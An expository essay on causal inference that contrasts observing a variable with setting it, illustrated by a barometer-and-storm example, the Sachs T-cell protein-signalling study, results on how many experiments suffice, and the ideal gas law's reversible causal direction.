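# Observing a Variable and Setting It: How Causal Direction and the Effects of Interventions Are Established

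## The difference between observing a variable and setting it

Observing a variable means recording the value it takes by itself, while setting it means giving it a value from outside the system. Much of the difficulty of causal inference, the study of whether and how much one thing influences another, arises because people often have data from observing variables but want to know what would happen if they set one. A survey or a weather log, for example, contains the values that variables took by themselves.

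*Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, an online introduction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with the example of a survey showing that people who exercise less weigh more. Lack of exercise may cause weight gain, or heavier people may exercise less because they find it less pleasant. Or something else, such as long hours at a desk, may cause both. Any correlation between two variables x and y could arise because x causes y, because y causes x, or because a common cause influences both. A bigger survey would measure the correlation more precisely but would not rule out any of these explanations.

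Correlation has no direction. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009), the computer scientist Judea Pearl recounts how Francis Galton discovered correlation in 1888 while comparing people's forearm length with their head size. When Galton scaled the axes suitably, the best-fitting line had the same slope whichever measurement he plotted against the other. He attributed the relation to common causes, but the slope would also have been the same either way if larger heads had caused longer forearms.

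### A barometer and a storm

A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and, a little later, brings a storm. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used this example in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) retells it. Some invented figures make it precise. Air pressure is low on 30% of days. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and any other pressure with probability 0.1. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it isn't, and its errors have nothing to do with the weather. A thousand typical days then look like this:

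| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 270 | 216 |
| Low | Not low | 30 | 24 |
| Not low | Low | 70 | 7 |
| Not low | Not low | 630 | 63 |

The joint probability of a combination of values is its share of all cases. Low pressure, a low reading and a storm occur together on 216 days in 1,000, so their joint probability is 0.216. The conditional probability of y given x, written P(y | x), is the share of cases with x that also have y, or P(x and y) divided by P(x). The barometer reads low on 340 of the 1,000 days, and 223 of those have a storm, so P(storm | reading low) is 223/340, or about 0.66. When the reading is not low, the probability of a storm is 87/660, or about 0.13. Over all days, it is 0.31.

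Two variables are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. The reading and the storm are clearly dependent. Among the low-pressure days, however, a storm follows on 216 of the 270 days with a low reading and on 24 of the 30 without one, a proportion of 0.8 in both cases. On the remaining days, the proportion is 0.1 whether or not the reading is low. Once the pressure is known, then, learning the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. This relation, in which two variables are independent given a third, is called conditional independence. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who built a theory of causation on such relations in 1956, said that the pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm.

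A cause cannot be defined as whatever makes its effect more probable, because probability-raising is always symmetric, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.66, but a storm also raises the probability of a low reading, from 0.34 to 0.72. Galton's slope was no guide to causal direction for the same reason.

### Diagrams and equations

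A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. The weather diagram is reading ← pressure → storm. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the diagram; adding one between pressure and storm would make pressure an indirect cause of storms. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. As Pearl stresses in the survey *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), an arrow only allows for an influence, which the data may show to be small, whereas a missing arrow asserts that there is none. The missing arrow from reading to storm represents the common knowledge that barometers don't cause storms, which is not in the table of days.

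Behind the diagram stand structural equations, one for each variable. Each has the form

y = f(direct causes of y, u),

where u is a disturbance, meaning everything else that bears on y and that the modeller leaves unexplained. Suppose the barometer malfunctions at random on one day in ten and then shows the opposite of the truth. Its equation makes the reading equal to the true state of the pressure when the instrument works and to the reverse when it fails, and u is whether it works today. That reproduces the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The storm has an equation of its own, with pressure as its input and a separate disturbance for humidity, wind and the rest.

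The equals sign in such an equation works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left. Pearl illustrates this with a circuit of two components. One doubles X to produce Y and the other adds 1 to Y to produce Z, so Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. These equations can be rearranged as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which have the same solutions. In the original circuit, forcing Y to be 0 overrides the doubler, so Z becomes 1 and X does not change. In a circuit wired according to the rearranged equations, Y determines X, so the same intervention makes X 0 and leaves Z unchanged. Without such an intervention, an observer could not tell the two circuits apart.

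### Chains, common causes and common effects

Two arrows can connect three variables in a row in three ways, and these patterns are enough to work out how dependence travels through a diagram of any size.

In a chain, x → m → y, x and y are dependent overall but independent among cases with the same value of m. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* illustrates this with invented figures for a world in which recessions make burglaries more likely and burglars set off alarms. An alarm sounds in about 4.5% of cases during a recession and 1.3% otherwise. Among cases with a burglar in the house, it sounds 90% of the time whether or not there is a recession.

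When m is a common cause, x ← m → y, x and y are also dependent but become independent once m is known, as the barometer and the storm did once the pressure was known. We therefore can't distinguish a chain from a common cause using observational data alone.

With a common effect, x → m ← y, the reverse happens, and holding m fixed makes two independent causes dependent. Burglars and earthquakes, for example, can both set off a burglar alarm. In another of Yudkowsky's tables, the probability of a burglar is about 1.7% whether or not there was an earthquake, so the two causes are independent. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglar rises to 63%. If the householder then hears that there was an earthquake, it falls back to 2%, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Pearl gives a smaller example with two fair coins. Their tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at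 least one came up tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 paper. It adds a fourth explanation for a correlation to the original three, since x and y may correlate only because someone chose the sample by a common effect of both. Holding more variables fixed is therefore not always safer than holding fewer.

Pearl's rule for larger diagrams, *d-separation*, combines these patterns. A path between two variables is any run of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks the path if either of these is true:

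- some variable in the set lies on the path as the middle of a chain or as a common cause;
- the path runs through a common effect, and neither that common effect nor anything further downstream of it is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between x and y, it d-separates them, and x and y are independent given that set.

A garden example illustrates the rule. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, each of these wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Two paths connect the sprinkler and the rain, one through the season, a common cause, and the other through the wet pavement, a common effect. Holding the season fixed blocks the first path, and the second is blocked as long as neither the wetness of the pavement nor its slipperiness is observed, so the sprinkler and the rain are independent within a season. Learning that the pavement is slippery opens the second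 path, because slipperiness is an effect of the wetness. Learning that it rained then makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

### The Markov condition

D-separation is a property of arrows on paper. The principle that connects it with actual frequencies is the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect (direct or indirect). Given the pressure, the storm is independent of the reading. An equivalent statement is that the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the barometer,

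P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure),

and indeed 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. The saving is large in bigger systems. Forty yes-or-no variables have more than a trillion combinations of values, but if each has only a few direct causes, forty short tables are enough.

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition follows from the structural equations whenever the disturbances are independent of one another and the diagram has no loops. On this view, the condition is a sign that the model includes enough variables, because a hidden common cause of two variables makes their disturbances dependent and the theorem then no longer applies. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat the condition more as an empirical assumption that well-chosen variables tend to satisfy. One of their arguments for it, given in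 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), is persuasive: randomised trials already depend on the condition. If a coin toss determines who takes a drug and the drug has no effect on recovery, taking it should be independent of recovery. Someone who rejects that step can't conclude from a trial that any drug works.

The condition has exceptions. Measurements on entangled quantum particles can correlate with no common cause that screens one off from the other. The condition can also fail when records are coarse. If storms and barometers both respond to the exact pressure but the log records only "low" or "not low", the barometer reading will contain extra information about the exact pressure, and so about the storm. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the condition need not hold in any genuinely chancy system; Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended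 it for such systems. Even where the condition holds, it only guarantees independences. Inferring anything from an independence found in data requires a further assumption, stability, which rules out coincidental cancellations.

### Setting the needle by hand

Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable x. This replaces the equation for x with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the diagram, it deletes the arrows into x and keeps the arrows out of it. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, gave a computer-checked proof that replacing the equation removes exactly the same dependencies as deleting the arrows. The same work contains a proof that setting a variable cannot change anything that is not downstream of it. However, setting a variable does not always change what is downstream. For example, if B copies A, and Y is 1 only when A and B differ, then A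 is a cause of Y on the diagram, but Y is 0 whatever value A is set to.

Now suppose somebody pushes the barometer's needle to "low" every morning. The factor P(reading | pressure) drops out of the product, since the pressure no longer has any say in the reading, and the others stay as they were:

P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

That is the ordinary rate of storms, against 0.66 on days when the barometer goes low by itself. The gap comes entirely from what an untouched needle reveals about the air. A low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to 0.794, and 0.794 × 0.8 + 0.206 × 0.1 is about 0.66. A needle under somebody's thumb reveals nothing. (The thumb must have no other connection with the weather. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, an experimenter who checked the air pressure first and set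 the dial to match would bring the correlation straight back.)

The general method is to drop the factors for the variables that someone sets and keep the rest. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) trace this method to the epidemiologist James Robins in 1986. It assumes that the remaining mechanisms stay the same, a property economists call autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in real systems, since giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms.

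Observing a variable and setting it sometimes give the same probability. No arrow enters pressure in the diagram, so P(storm | do(pressure low)) is 0.8, the same as P(storm | pressure low). Even when the two probabilities differ, the observed one is sometimes the right one to use. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, imagines that moderate drinkers of red wine have fewer heart attacks only because their social and economic circumstances lead them both to drink wine and to live healthily. An insurer can use this correlation to set premiums because it needs only a prediction about people who already drink, but an epidemiologist who used it to decide whether to recommend wine to everyone would be badly misled.

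The table of days fits another diagram just as well, one in which the reading drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm (reading → pressure → storm). With suitable probabilities, this chain yields exactly the same four rows and the same conditional independence. But if this diagram were correct, pushing the needle to "low" would bring storms with probability 0.66. Nobody takes that idea seriously, because people know how barometers work, but there may be no such knowledge about exercise and weight, or about two proteins in a cell. Pearl concludes that every causal claim from observational data rests on some causal assumption that those data cannot test.

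Anyone who wants to act on a correlation needs to know whether one variable causes the other, which one is the cause, and how large the effect would be if someone set the cause. Spirtes divides the subject in nearly the same way, into finding causal models and using them to predict what a manipulation would do. Knowing the direction can still leave the size of the effect unknown, since a hidden common cause may be responsible for any part of the correlation.

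## Proteins in immune cells: finding direction by setting one variable and watching another

Suppose two models describe the same pair of variables. In model A, x causes y. The variable x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and y = 0.6x + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 0.64 and independent of x. Model B swaps the roles of x and y, so y is standard normal and x = 0.6y + noise, where the noise has the same distribution and is independent of y.

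In model A the variance of y is 0.6² + 0.64 = 1, and the correlation between x and y is 0.6. The same calculation gives the same numbers in model B. A joint normal distribution depends only on the means, the variances and the correlation, so the two models assign the same probability to every possible set of observations, and more observations cannot distinguish them.

Both models also predict that y averages 1.2 when x happens to be 2. Their predictions differ if somebody sets x to 2. In A, the equation for y still holds, so y averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In B, the intervention replaces the equation for x, and y keeps its mean of 0 because it never depended on x. A few dozen cases would be plenty to tell these results apart.

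### Four possible results

Outside the example, a common cause might also explain the correlation, so it helps to set each variable in turn. If x and y were correlated to begin with, there are four possible results:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Only y responds (when someone sets x) | x causes y, directly or through other variables |
| Only x responds (when someone sets y) | y causes x, directly or through other variables |
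| Neither responds | A common cause, or a sample chosen by a common effect |
| Each responds to the other | Feedback, or a constraint that ties the two together |

With either of the first two results, x and y may also share a common cause. If y rose by 0.6 for each unit of x in the observations but by only 0.4 when someone set x, a common cause could account for the remaining 0.2. The last result doesn't fit any diagram without loops. It may mean that x and y influence each other over time, or that a deterministic relation, such as the law connecting a gas's pressure and volume, prevents either from changing alone.

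The test depends on the original correlation. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, consider a researcher who sets x, sees no response in y and has no other data. It may be that y causes x, or the two may be unrelated. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because setting x removes any influence that y had on it. A second experiment that sets y would distinguish them, and so would observational data if x and y had no hidden common cause.

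A missing response is weaker evidence than a response, partly because a cause can act along two paths that cancel. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, a, b and c. The first, a, raises the probability of b from about 22% to 69%, and b makes c less likely. But a also makes c more likely by a direct route. Among cases with b, c occurs 60% of the time with a and 20% without it; among cases without b, the figures are 92% and 84%. Setting a to "yes" therefore gives c a probability of

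0.6875 × 0.60 + 0.3125 × 0.92 = 0.70,

and setting a to "no" gives

0.2188 × 0.20 + 0.7812 × 0.84 = 0.70.

An experimenter who didn't measure b would conclude that a has no influence on c. In Woodward's (2007) terms, a is a direct cause of c but not a total cause, since intervening on a total cause alone has to make a difference to the effect.

Holding b fixed reveals the influence in that example, but Eberhardt also constructs a case in which no such experiment on the measured variables would reveal it. In this case, x acts on z directly, but a hidden variable, present 40% of the time, determines whether x raises or lowers the probability of z. Where x matters, it lowers the probability of z from 0.80 to 0.65 when the hidden variable is present and raises it from 0.80 to 0.90 when that variable is absent. The average change is 0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0. Randomising the measured variables,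 singly or in pairs, gives exactly the same probabilities as a model without the arrow from x to z.

Exact cancellation requires a precise balance of numbers, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the numbers were arbitrary. Near-cancellation is a more practical worry, because it leaves an effect too small to detect with the available sample. The experimenter may also have changed x too little, or in the wrong circumstances. For example, filling a car's tank makes no difference to whether the engine starts if the battery is dead.

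### Eleven molecules in a T cell

When a signal reaches a T cell, a type of white blood cell, it starts a cascade in which molecules activate one another, often by attaching a phosphate group. Over about two decades, biochemists had assembled a map of these influences from many separate studies. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs and colleagues (2005) tried to derive the map from a single dataset, with no prior information about which molecules act on which.

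The researchers measured 11 proteins and phospholipids (fatty molecules, some of which carry signals) in individual human T cells. They used flow cytometry, in which fluorescent antibodies attach to particular forms of a molecule and a machine reads their brightness cell by cell. Of the nine experimental conditions, two used only general stimulation, which activates the whole network. The other seven each used a chemical that targeted a particular point in the network. Five of these chemicals were inhibitors, one activated the protein PKC and one activated the protein PKA. The researchers stopped all reactions 15 minutes after stimulation. The complete data set had 5,400 points.

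For a single pair of molecules, the reasoning is the same as in the four-outcome test. If inhibiting X lowers both X and Y, while inhibiting Y lowers only Y, then X is upstream of Y. But most pairs of the 11 molecules were correlated, and an experiment on X can't show by itself whether X acts on Y directly. The researchers therefore used a program that changed a diagram one arrow at a time and scored each version, with higher scores for fitting the data closely and lower scores for complexity. They averaged 500 high-scoring diagrams and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them.

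The result had 17 arrows. Fifteen corresponded to well-established connections, although one of these, between the protein PLC-γ and the phospholipid PIP3, pointed the wrong way. The other two were less well known, but earlier studies had reported the one from PKC to PKA in rat heart cells and the one from Erk to Akt in colon cancer cells. Three established connections were missing.

The diagram is sparse because it has no arrow between two correlated proteins if they are conditionally independent given other proteins. Raf activates Mek, which activates Erk, so Raf and Erk are correlated, but the diagram has no arrow from Raf to Erk because Mek accounts for the correlation. p38 and Jnk are also correlated but have no arrow between them, because PKA and PKC are common causes of both. Although none of the chemicals targeted Raf, the arrow from Raf to Mek had the correct direction because other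 arrows in the diagram constrained it.

PKC acts on Mek through Raf. The diagram contained that path, but it also had an apparently redundant arrow straight from PKC to Mek. Raf can carry phosphate groups at several sites, and the antibody detected only one of them. Sachs and colleagues explain the extra arrow as a second route, through Raf molecules with phosphate groups at the other sites. The arrow counts as direct only because the experiment did not measure those forms of Raf.

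To find out what the interventions had contributed, the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,200 points from cells that had received only general stimulation. They found ten connections, none with a direction. Eight of these were established or previously reported, and the analysis missed ten others. The smaller sample may explain some of the missing connections, since accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers randomly cut the full data set to 420 points. But a larger sample would not necessarily have revealed the directions, for the same reason that it would not separate models A and B.

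Patterns of independence in observational data can sometimes show which way an arrow points, but here the results were poor. *Reproducing the causal signalling network in Sachs et al., Science (2005)*, a worked example for the bnlearn software package, reports a reanalysis of the unperturbed cells using linear correlations. The reanalysis produced eight connections, but only two had a direction, from p38 to PKC and from Jnk to PKC. Both arrows point the other way in the published diagram.

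### Suppressing Erk

The researchers could also test the diagram by suppressing Erk, which none of the original chemicals directly targeted. According to the diagram, this should change Akt, which is downstream of Erk. It should not change PKA, even though PKA and Erk were correlated, because the arrow runs from PKA to Erk.

Sachs and colleagues separately suppressed the two forms of Erk, Erk1 and Erk2, using small interfering RNA, short strands of genetic material that stop a cell from making a chosen protein. When they suppressed Erk1, phosphorylated Akt fell to about the level in unstimulated cells (p = 0.000094), while PKA showed no significant change (p = 0.28). Suppressing Erk2 did not affect Akt.

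The drop in Akt is good evidence that Erk1 influences it, possibly through other molecules. The evidence that Erk1 does not influence PKA is weaker, because a high p-value can't exclude a small effect. Still, PKA was correlated with the variable that the experimenters changed but did not respond to the change, just as air pressure does not respond when someone pushes a barometer's needle.

### Doubts about the reference network

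The T-cell data became a standard test for new methods of finding causal diagrams. Researchers usually score a method by how closely its output matches the consensus map, but the map itself may be wrong. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2026) lists several reasons for doubt. The chemicals may have hit more than their intended targets, unmeasured molecules may be common causes of measured ones, and the map does not always agree with the data. The network may also contain loops. Sachs and colleagues had already raised the problem of loops, since cell signalling is full of feedback and their method could not represent it. They thought this was the most likely reason for the three missing arrows.

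There is no single agreed version of the map. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses 20 arrows, which matches the 17 that Sachs and colleagues found plus the three they missed. *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* uses 18, the number of well-established connections in the original count. A method scored against the longer list can gain credit for agreeing with the 2005 analysis on its two least established arrows. The 85% cut-off is another weak point, and *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* (2013) calls it arbitrary.

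The Erk experiment did not use the map as its standard, so none of this weakens its result. But small differences in score between methods on this benchmark are probably weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### What counts as setting a variable

If a chemical acts on two proteins at once, a change further down the cascade can't be credited to either with confidence. Eberhardt and Scheines call this a "fat-hand" intervention in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. The philosopher James Woodward proposed four conditions that exclude it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, a manipulation I is an intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, if:

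1. I is the only cause of X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it;
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X;
3. nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
4. I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but the experience of being treated helps them recover. Patients who take the drug then recover more often, even though the experimenter chose who took it. The act of giving the drug affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. Giving the comparison group a dummy pill solves the problem because both groups then get the same benefit from being treated. The third condition rules out an experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer's dial.

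Randomisation, which the statistician Ronald Fisher championed in the 1930s, meets most of these conditions without requiring anyone to know what the other causes are. If a coin toss determines who takes a drug, and everyone complies, the usual reasons for taking the drug no longer affect who takes it. Nothing that affects a patient's health affects the coin. Age, wealth and causes that nobody has thought of still influence recovery, but they no longer vary with the treatment, except by chance in a finite sample. As Eberhardt and Scheines point out, any correlation that remains between the treatment and another variable therefore can't come from an unmeasured common cause. Its direction is also known, because the coin alone determines the treatment and the other variable can't have influenced it.

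Randomisation does not secure the second condition, however. If the coin determines who gets a pill, it also determines who gets the placebo effect.

Some useful experiments fail the first condition. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes. Education and parents' wealth would still affect their total income, so the arrows into income would remain. This is a "soft" intervention, unlike a "hard" one, which takes complete control of a variable. If researchers hand out the money at random, they can compare those who received it with those who didn't. But the correlation between total income and health would still be misleading, because family background may influence both. Suppressing Erk was presumably a soft intervention too, since it reduced the amount of the protein without fixing its activity at a chosen level.

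### Pearl's definition and the charge of circularity

Pearl's do(x) is a change to the equations, so it doesn't require a coin, a chemical or anything else in the world that could bring the change about. Woodward's conditions describe a process that changes X, always with respect to a particular Y.

Pearl and Woodward also measure an effect differently. For Pearl, the causal effect of setting x to 2 in model A is the entire resulting distribution of y, including the contribution of the noise, which has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64. Woodward compares two settings of x in the same circumstances. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises y by 1.2, whatever the value of the noise.

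Philosophers have often objected that defining causation in terms of manipulation is circular, because to manipulate X is to cause X to change. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid this circularity with an agency theory, which says that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argued that people know what it is to bring something about from their own experience of acting, before they have any general concept of a cause.

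The theory has two serious difficulties. First, a free act can still mislead, as the placebo and the barometer show, and excluding such acts requires conditions that have nothing to do with freedom. Second, many causes are beyond anyone's control. Menzies and Price discuss the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which was caused by friction between continental plates. They answer that the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. But a small model can look like the real thing and behave quite differently. The same causal processes must operate in both, so the answer relies on the concept of cause again.

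Woodward concedes that "intervention" is a causal term and gives up on defining causation without using causal terms. His account is still not trivial, because none of its four conditions mentions whether X causes Y. A researcher can know that a coin determined the treatment, and that the coin can't affect recovery in any other way, without knowing whether the treatment works. The researcher can then use knowledge of some causal relations to learn about another. Pearl's definition is more open to the charge of triviality, because the mechanisms it leaves undisturbed include whatever mechanism connects x to y.

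This defence seems right, at least for anyone interested in how we learn from experiments. If researchers had to know the effect of X before they could recognise an intervention on it, experiments would be pointless. The account also implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, because watering would have changed the outcome. This conflicts with rival theories on which causes must transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to their effects.

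### How many experiments are enough

Setting every variable in turn takes more experiments as a system grows, and holding all the others fixed each time takes far more. In *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) write that the second strategy could require 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each. They proved that N − 1 experiments are always enough to determine the causal relations among more than two variables if each experiment randomises one variable and the researcher records all the others.

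Combining experiment with observation reduces the number of experiments needed. Setting X hides its normal causes, but the other variables still behave naturally, so their conditional independences show which of them are directly connected. Suppose Z causes both X and Y, and Y also causes X. A researcher who doesn't know this unluckily starts by randomising X. Neither Y nor Z responds, but the data show that they are directly connected. The researcher then randomises Y. X responds and Z doesn't, and the data show that X and Z are also directly connected.

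Those two experiments are enough to identify one diagram from the 25 that are possible for three variables. Neither X nor Y causes Z, so their connections with Z must run from Z to X and from Z to Y. Y must act on X directly, because the only possible indirect route is through Z, which Y does not affect. With only two variables, the worst case still takes two experiments, one of which can be plain observation.

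Randomising several variables at once, each independently of the others, is far more efficient. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then sufficient, rounding the logarithm down if it isn't a whole number. For eight variables this means four experiments instead of seven. The following scheme works:

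| Experiment | Variables set at random | Variables left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | None | All |

For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments sets one and leaves the other alone. The fourth shows which pairs have a direct connection. For example, the first experiment sets variable 8 and leaves variable 3 free. If the two have a direct connection and 3 responds, the arrow must run from 8 to 3, because an arrow the other way would create a loop. If they have a direct connection but 3 doesn't respond, the arrow runs from 3 to 8. The fourth experiment is necessary because the researcher sets variable 8 in all of the first three, which hides everything that acts on it. With seven variables, the researcher can avoid this, and three experiments are enough.

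For the 11 molecules in the T cells, the corresponding numbers would be ten experiments or four. These figures depend on strong assumptions:

- the diagram has no loops and no hidden common causes;
- the way cases entered the sample creates no dependences;
- stability holds, so no influences cancel;
- the data reveal every conditional independence without error;
- researchers can set any variable they like.

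Several of these are doubtful for a cell. Hidden common causes would also raise the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that the causal relations among N measured variables could then be found with N experiments that each set one variable, or 2 log₂(N) experiments that can set several at once.

Soft interventions can reduce the number of experiments further. Eberhardt and Scheines proved that one is enough if it applies independent soft interventions to many variables at once, because these leave all the arrows in place. But the analysis then has to test for independence while holding many other variables fixed, which divides the data into small groups and requires a much larger sample.

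### Large networks and chain reactions

Guarantees for the worst possible diagram can be too pessimistic for typical ones. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the average case when researchers choose at random which variables to set, one per experiment. It replaces ordinary stability with the assumption that setting a variable shifts each of its effects by more than a detectable amount and shifts nothing else. This excludes the undetected effects that can spoil the four-outcome test. The assumption can still hold when there are hidden common causes, since these do not make one variable respond when someone sets the other.

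The method tries to order the variables so that those that respond come after those that researchers set. An error is a true arrow that runs against this ordering. In dense random networks, where each pair of variables has a fixed chance of a connection, the expected share of errors shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the number of variables d grows. In sparse networks, which are often more realistic, the proven bound on the average share does not shrink. The variation around the average does, so results differ less from one large network to the next but do not necessarily become more accurate.

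Stronger assumptions about how a system works can make it much easier to find causal direction. *Causal Discovery in Action* (Panayiotou and Şimşek, 2026) studies chain reactions like those in a Rube Goldberg machine, where a ball knocks over a domino, which presses a button, which opens a gate. The order of events in such a machine doesn't reliably show what caused what, because two buttons may go down at the same moment and trigger different mechanisms, or a button may release a distant platform after a delay.

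Holding one object in place is more informative. Panayiotou and Şimşek assume that each object except the first has exactly one trigger and can't move without it. An object is then downstream of the blocked one if and only if it never moves while the block is in place. Blocking each object in turn shows which objects are downstream of it, and removing the indirect connections leaves the diagram.

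An unrelated object sometimes stays still by chance, so after only a few runs it may look downstream of the blocked object. A downstream object can't be mistaken for an unrelated one, because it never moves during a block. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially as the runs are repeated. For ten objects, if every unrelated object moves in at least half of the runs, the paper's formula implies that 15 blocked runs per object are enough to recover the whole diagram with 95% probability.

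The method relies on the assumption that each object has a single trigger. If either of two triggers could move an object, blocking one would not reliably stop it, and the method could miss a real cause. Cells often have such alternative routes, such as PKC's two paths to Mek.

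## Gas in a cylinder: a law that can be used in both directions

Under the ideal gas law, the pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to its temperature: PV = kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k depends only on the amount of gas. For an ideal gas, the relation is exact. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third.

One mole of gas at 300 K and 100 kilopascals, roughly atmospheric pressure, fills 24.9 litres. Suppose it sits in a cylinder with a piston on top. A pin can lock the piston in place. Without the pin, the piston slides until the gas pushes up exactly as hard as the load pushes down. Four experiments are then possible:

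| Piston | What someone changes | What responds | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Temperature, from 300 K to 330 K | Pressure rises by 10%, to 110 kPa | Volume |
| Free, under a fixed weight | Temperature, from 300 K to 330 K | Volume rises by 10%, to 27.4 litres | Pressure |
| Locked again at half the height | Volume, from 24.9 to 12.5 litres | Pressure doubles, to 200 kPa | Temperature |
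| Free | Load, from 100 to 200 kPa | Volume halves, to 12.5 litres | Temperature |

Temperature and volume determine the pressure of the gas when the piston is locked. If the piston is free to move, temperature and pressure determine the volume instead, although the same equation holds in both cases.

Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, notes that the gas law, unlike a structural equation, isn't an assignment as it stands. Whether it becomes "set P to kT/V" or "set V to kT/P" depends on the experiment. Pearl's doubling circuit raised a similar problem, but there the two causal directions belonged to two differently wired circuits, while in the gas cylinder pulling out a pin reverses the direction.

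### Simon's causal ordering

In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to get causal direction from symmetric equations. The method needs as many equations as unknowns. It first solves the smallest groups of equations that can be solved on their own, then substitutes the resulting values into the remaining equations and repeats. If one variable must be solved for before another can be, the first is the cause of the second.

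Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, applies the method to the gas. If the cylinder stands in a water bath at 330 K and the pin is in, the equations are:

- T = 330
- V = 24.9
- PV = kT

The equations for T and V each contain one unknown, so they can be solved first. The gas law contains three unknowns, so it can be solved only once T and V are known. It then gives P = 110, and the diagram is T → P ← V.

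If the pin is out and the load is 100 kPa, the equation P = 100 replaces V = 24.9. T and P are now determined first, and the gas law then gives V = 27.4, so the diagram is T → V ← P. Replacing one equation has reversed the arrow between pressure and volume, although the gas law has not changed.

Some equations can only be solved together. For example, neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 2 gives the value of x or y by itself, so the method gives no order between x and y.

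The method cannot produce causal conclusions from algebra alone. In the locked cylinder at 330 K, P is 110, so P = 110 could replace V = 24.9. The new equations have the same solution, but the causal arrow between pressure and volume is reversed. Their predictions fail only when something changes. If the bath cools to 300 K, they predict that the gas will shrink to 22.7 litres at constant pressure, but the pin holds the volume and the pressure falls to 100 kPa. Each equation therefore has to describe a separate mechanism that can change while the others stay as they are. Knowing that a pin holds the volume and that nothing holds the pressure is already causal knowledge. As Weinberger says, Simon's method makes such assumptions explicit but doesn't remove the need for them.

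### The elusive cylinder

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1998 that the gas law has no causal direction until someone specifies the apparatus. Hausman, Stern and Weinberger extended this argument in *Systems without a Graphical Causal Representation* (2014) with a device they called the elusive cylinder, a gas cylinder in a water bath with a frictionless piston, a weight on the piston and a lock. The lock's setting, X, is 0 when the piston can move and 1, 2 or 3 when the piston is held at one of three heights.

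The device has two causal diagrams:

- locked: bath → temperature → pressure ← volume ← X
- free: bath → temperature → volume ← pressure ← weight

An acyclic diagram cannot contain both an arrow from volume to pressure and an arrow from pressure to volume, because together they make a loop. Adding a common cause can correct a mistaken arrow, as air pressure does in the barometer example, but both arrows here are correct.

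The cylinder differs from effect modification, in which a third variable changes the size of an effect. A switch turns on a lamp only if the house has power, but the diagram switch → lamp ← power is correct with or without power, since the lamp never acts on the switch. The cylinder also differs from feedback. Education raises income, and a higher income can later pay for more education, so both arrows belong in one diagram. In the cylinder, the dependence between the settled values runs in only one direction at any given setting of the lock.

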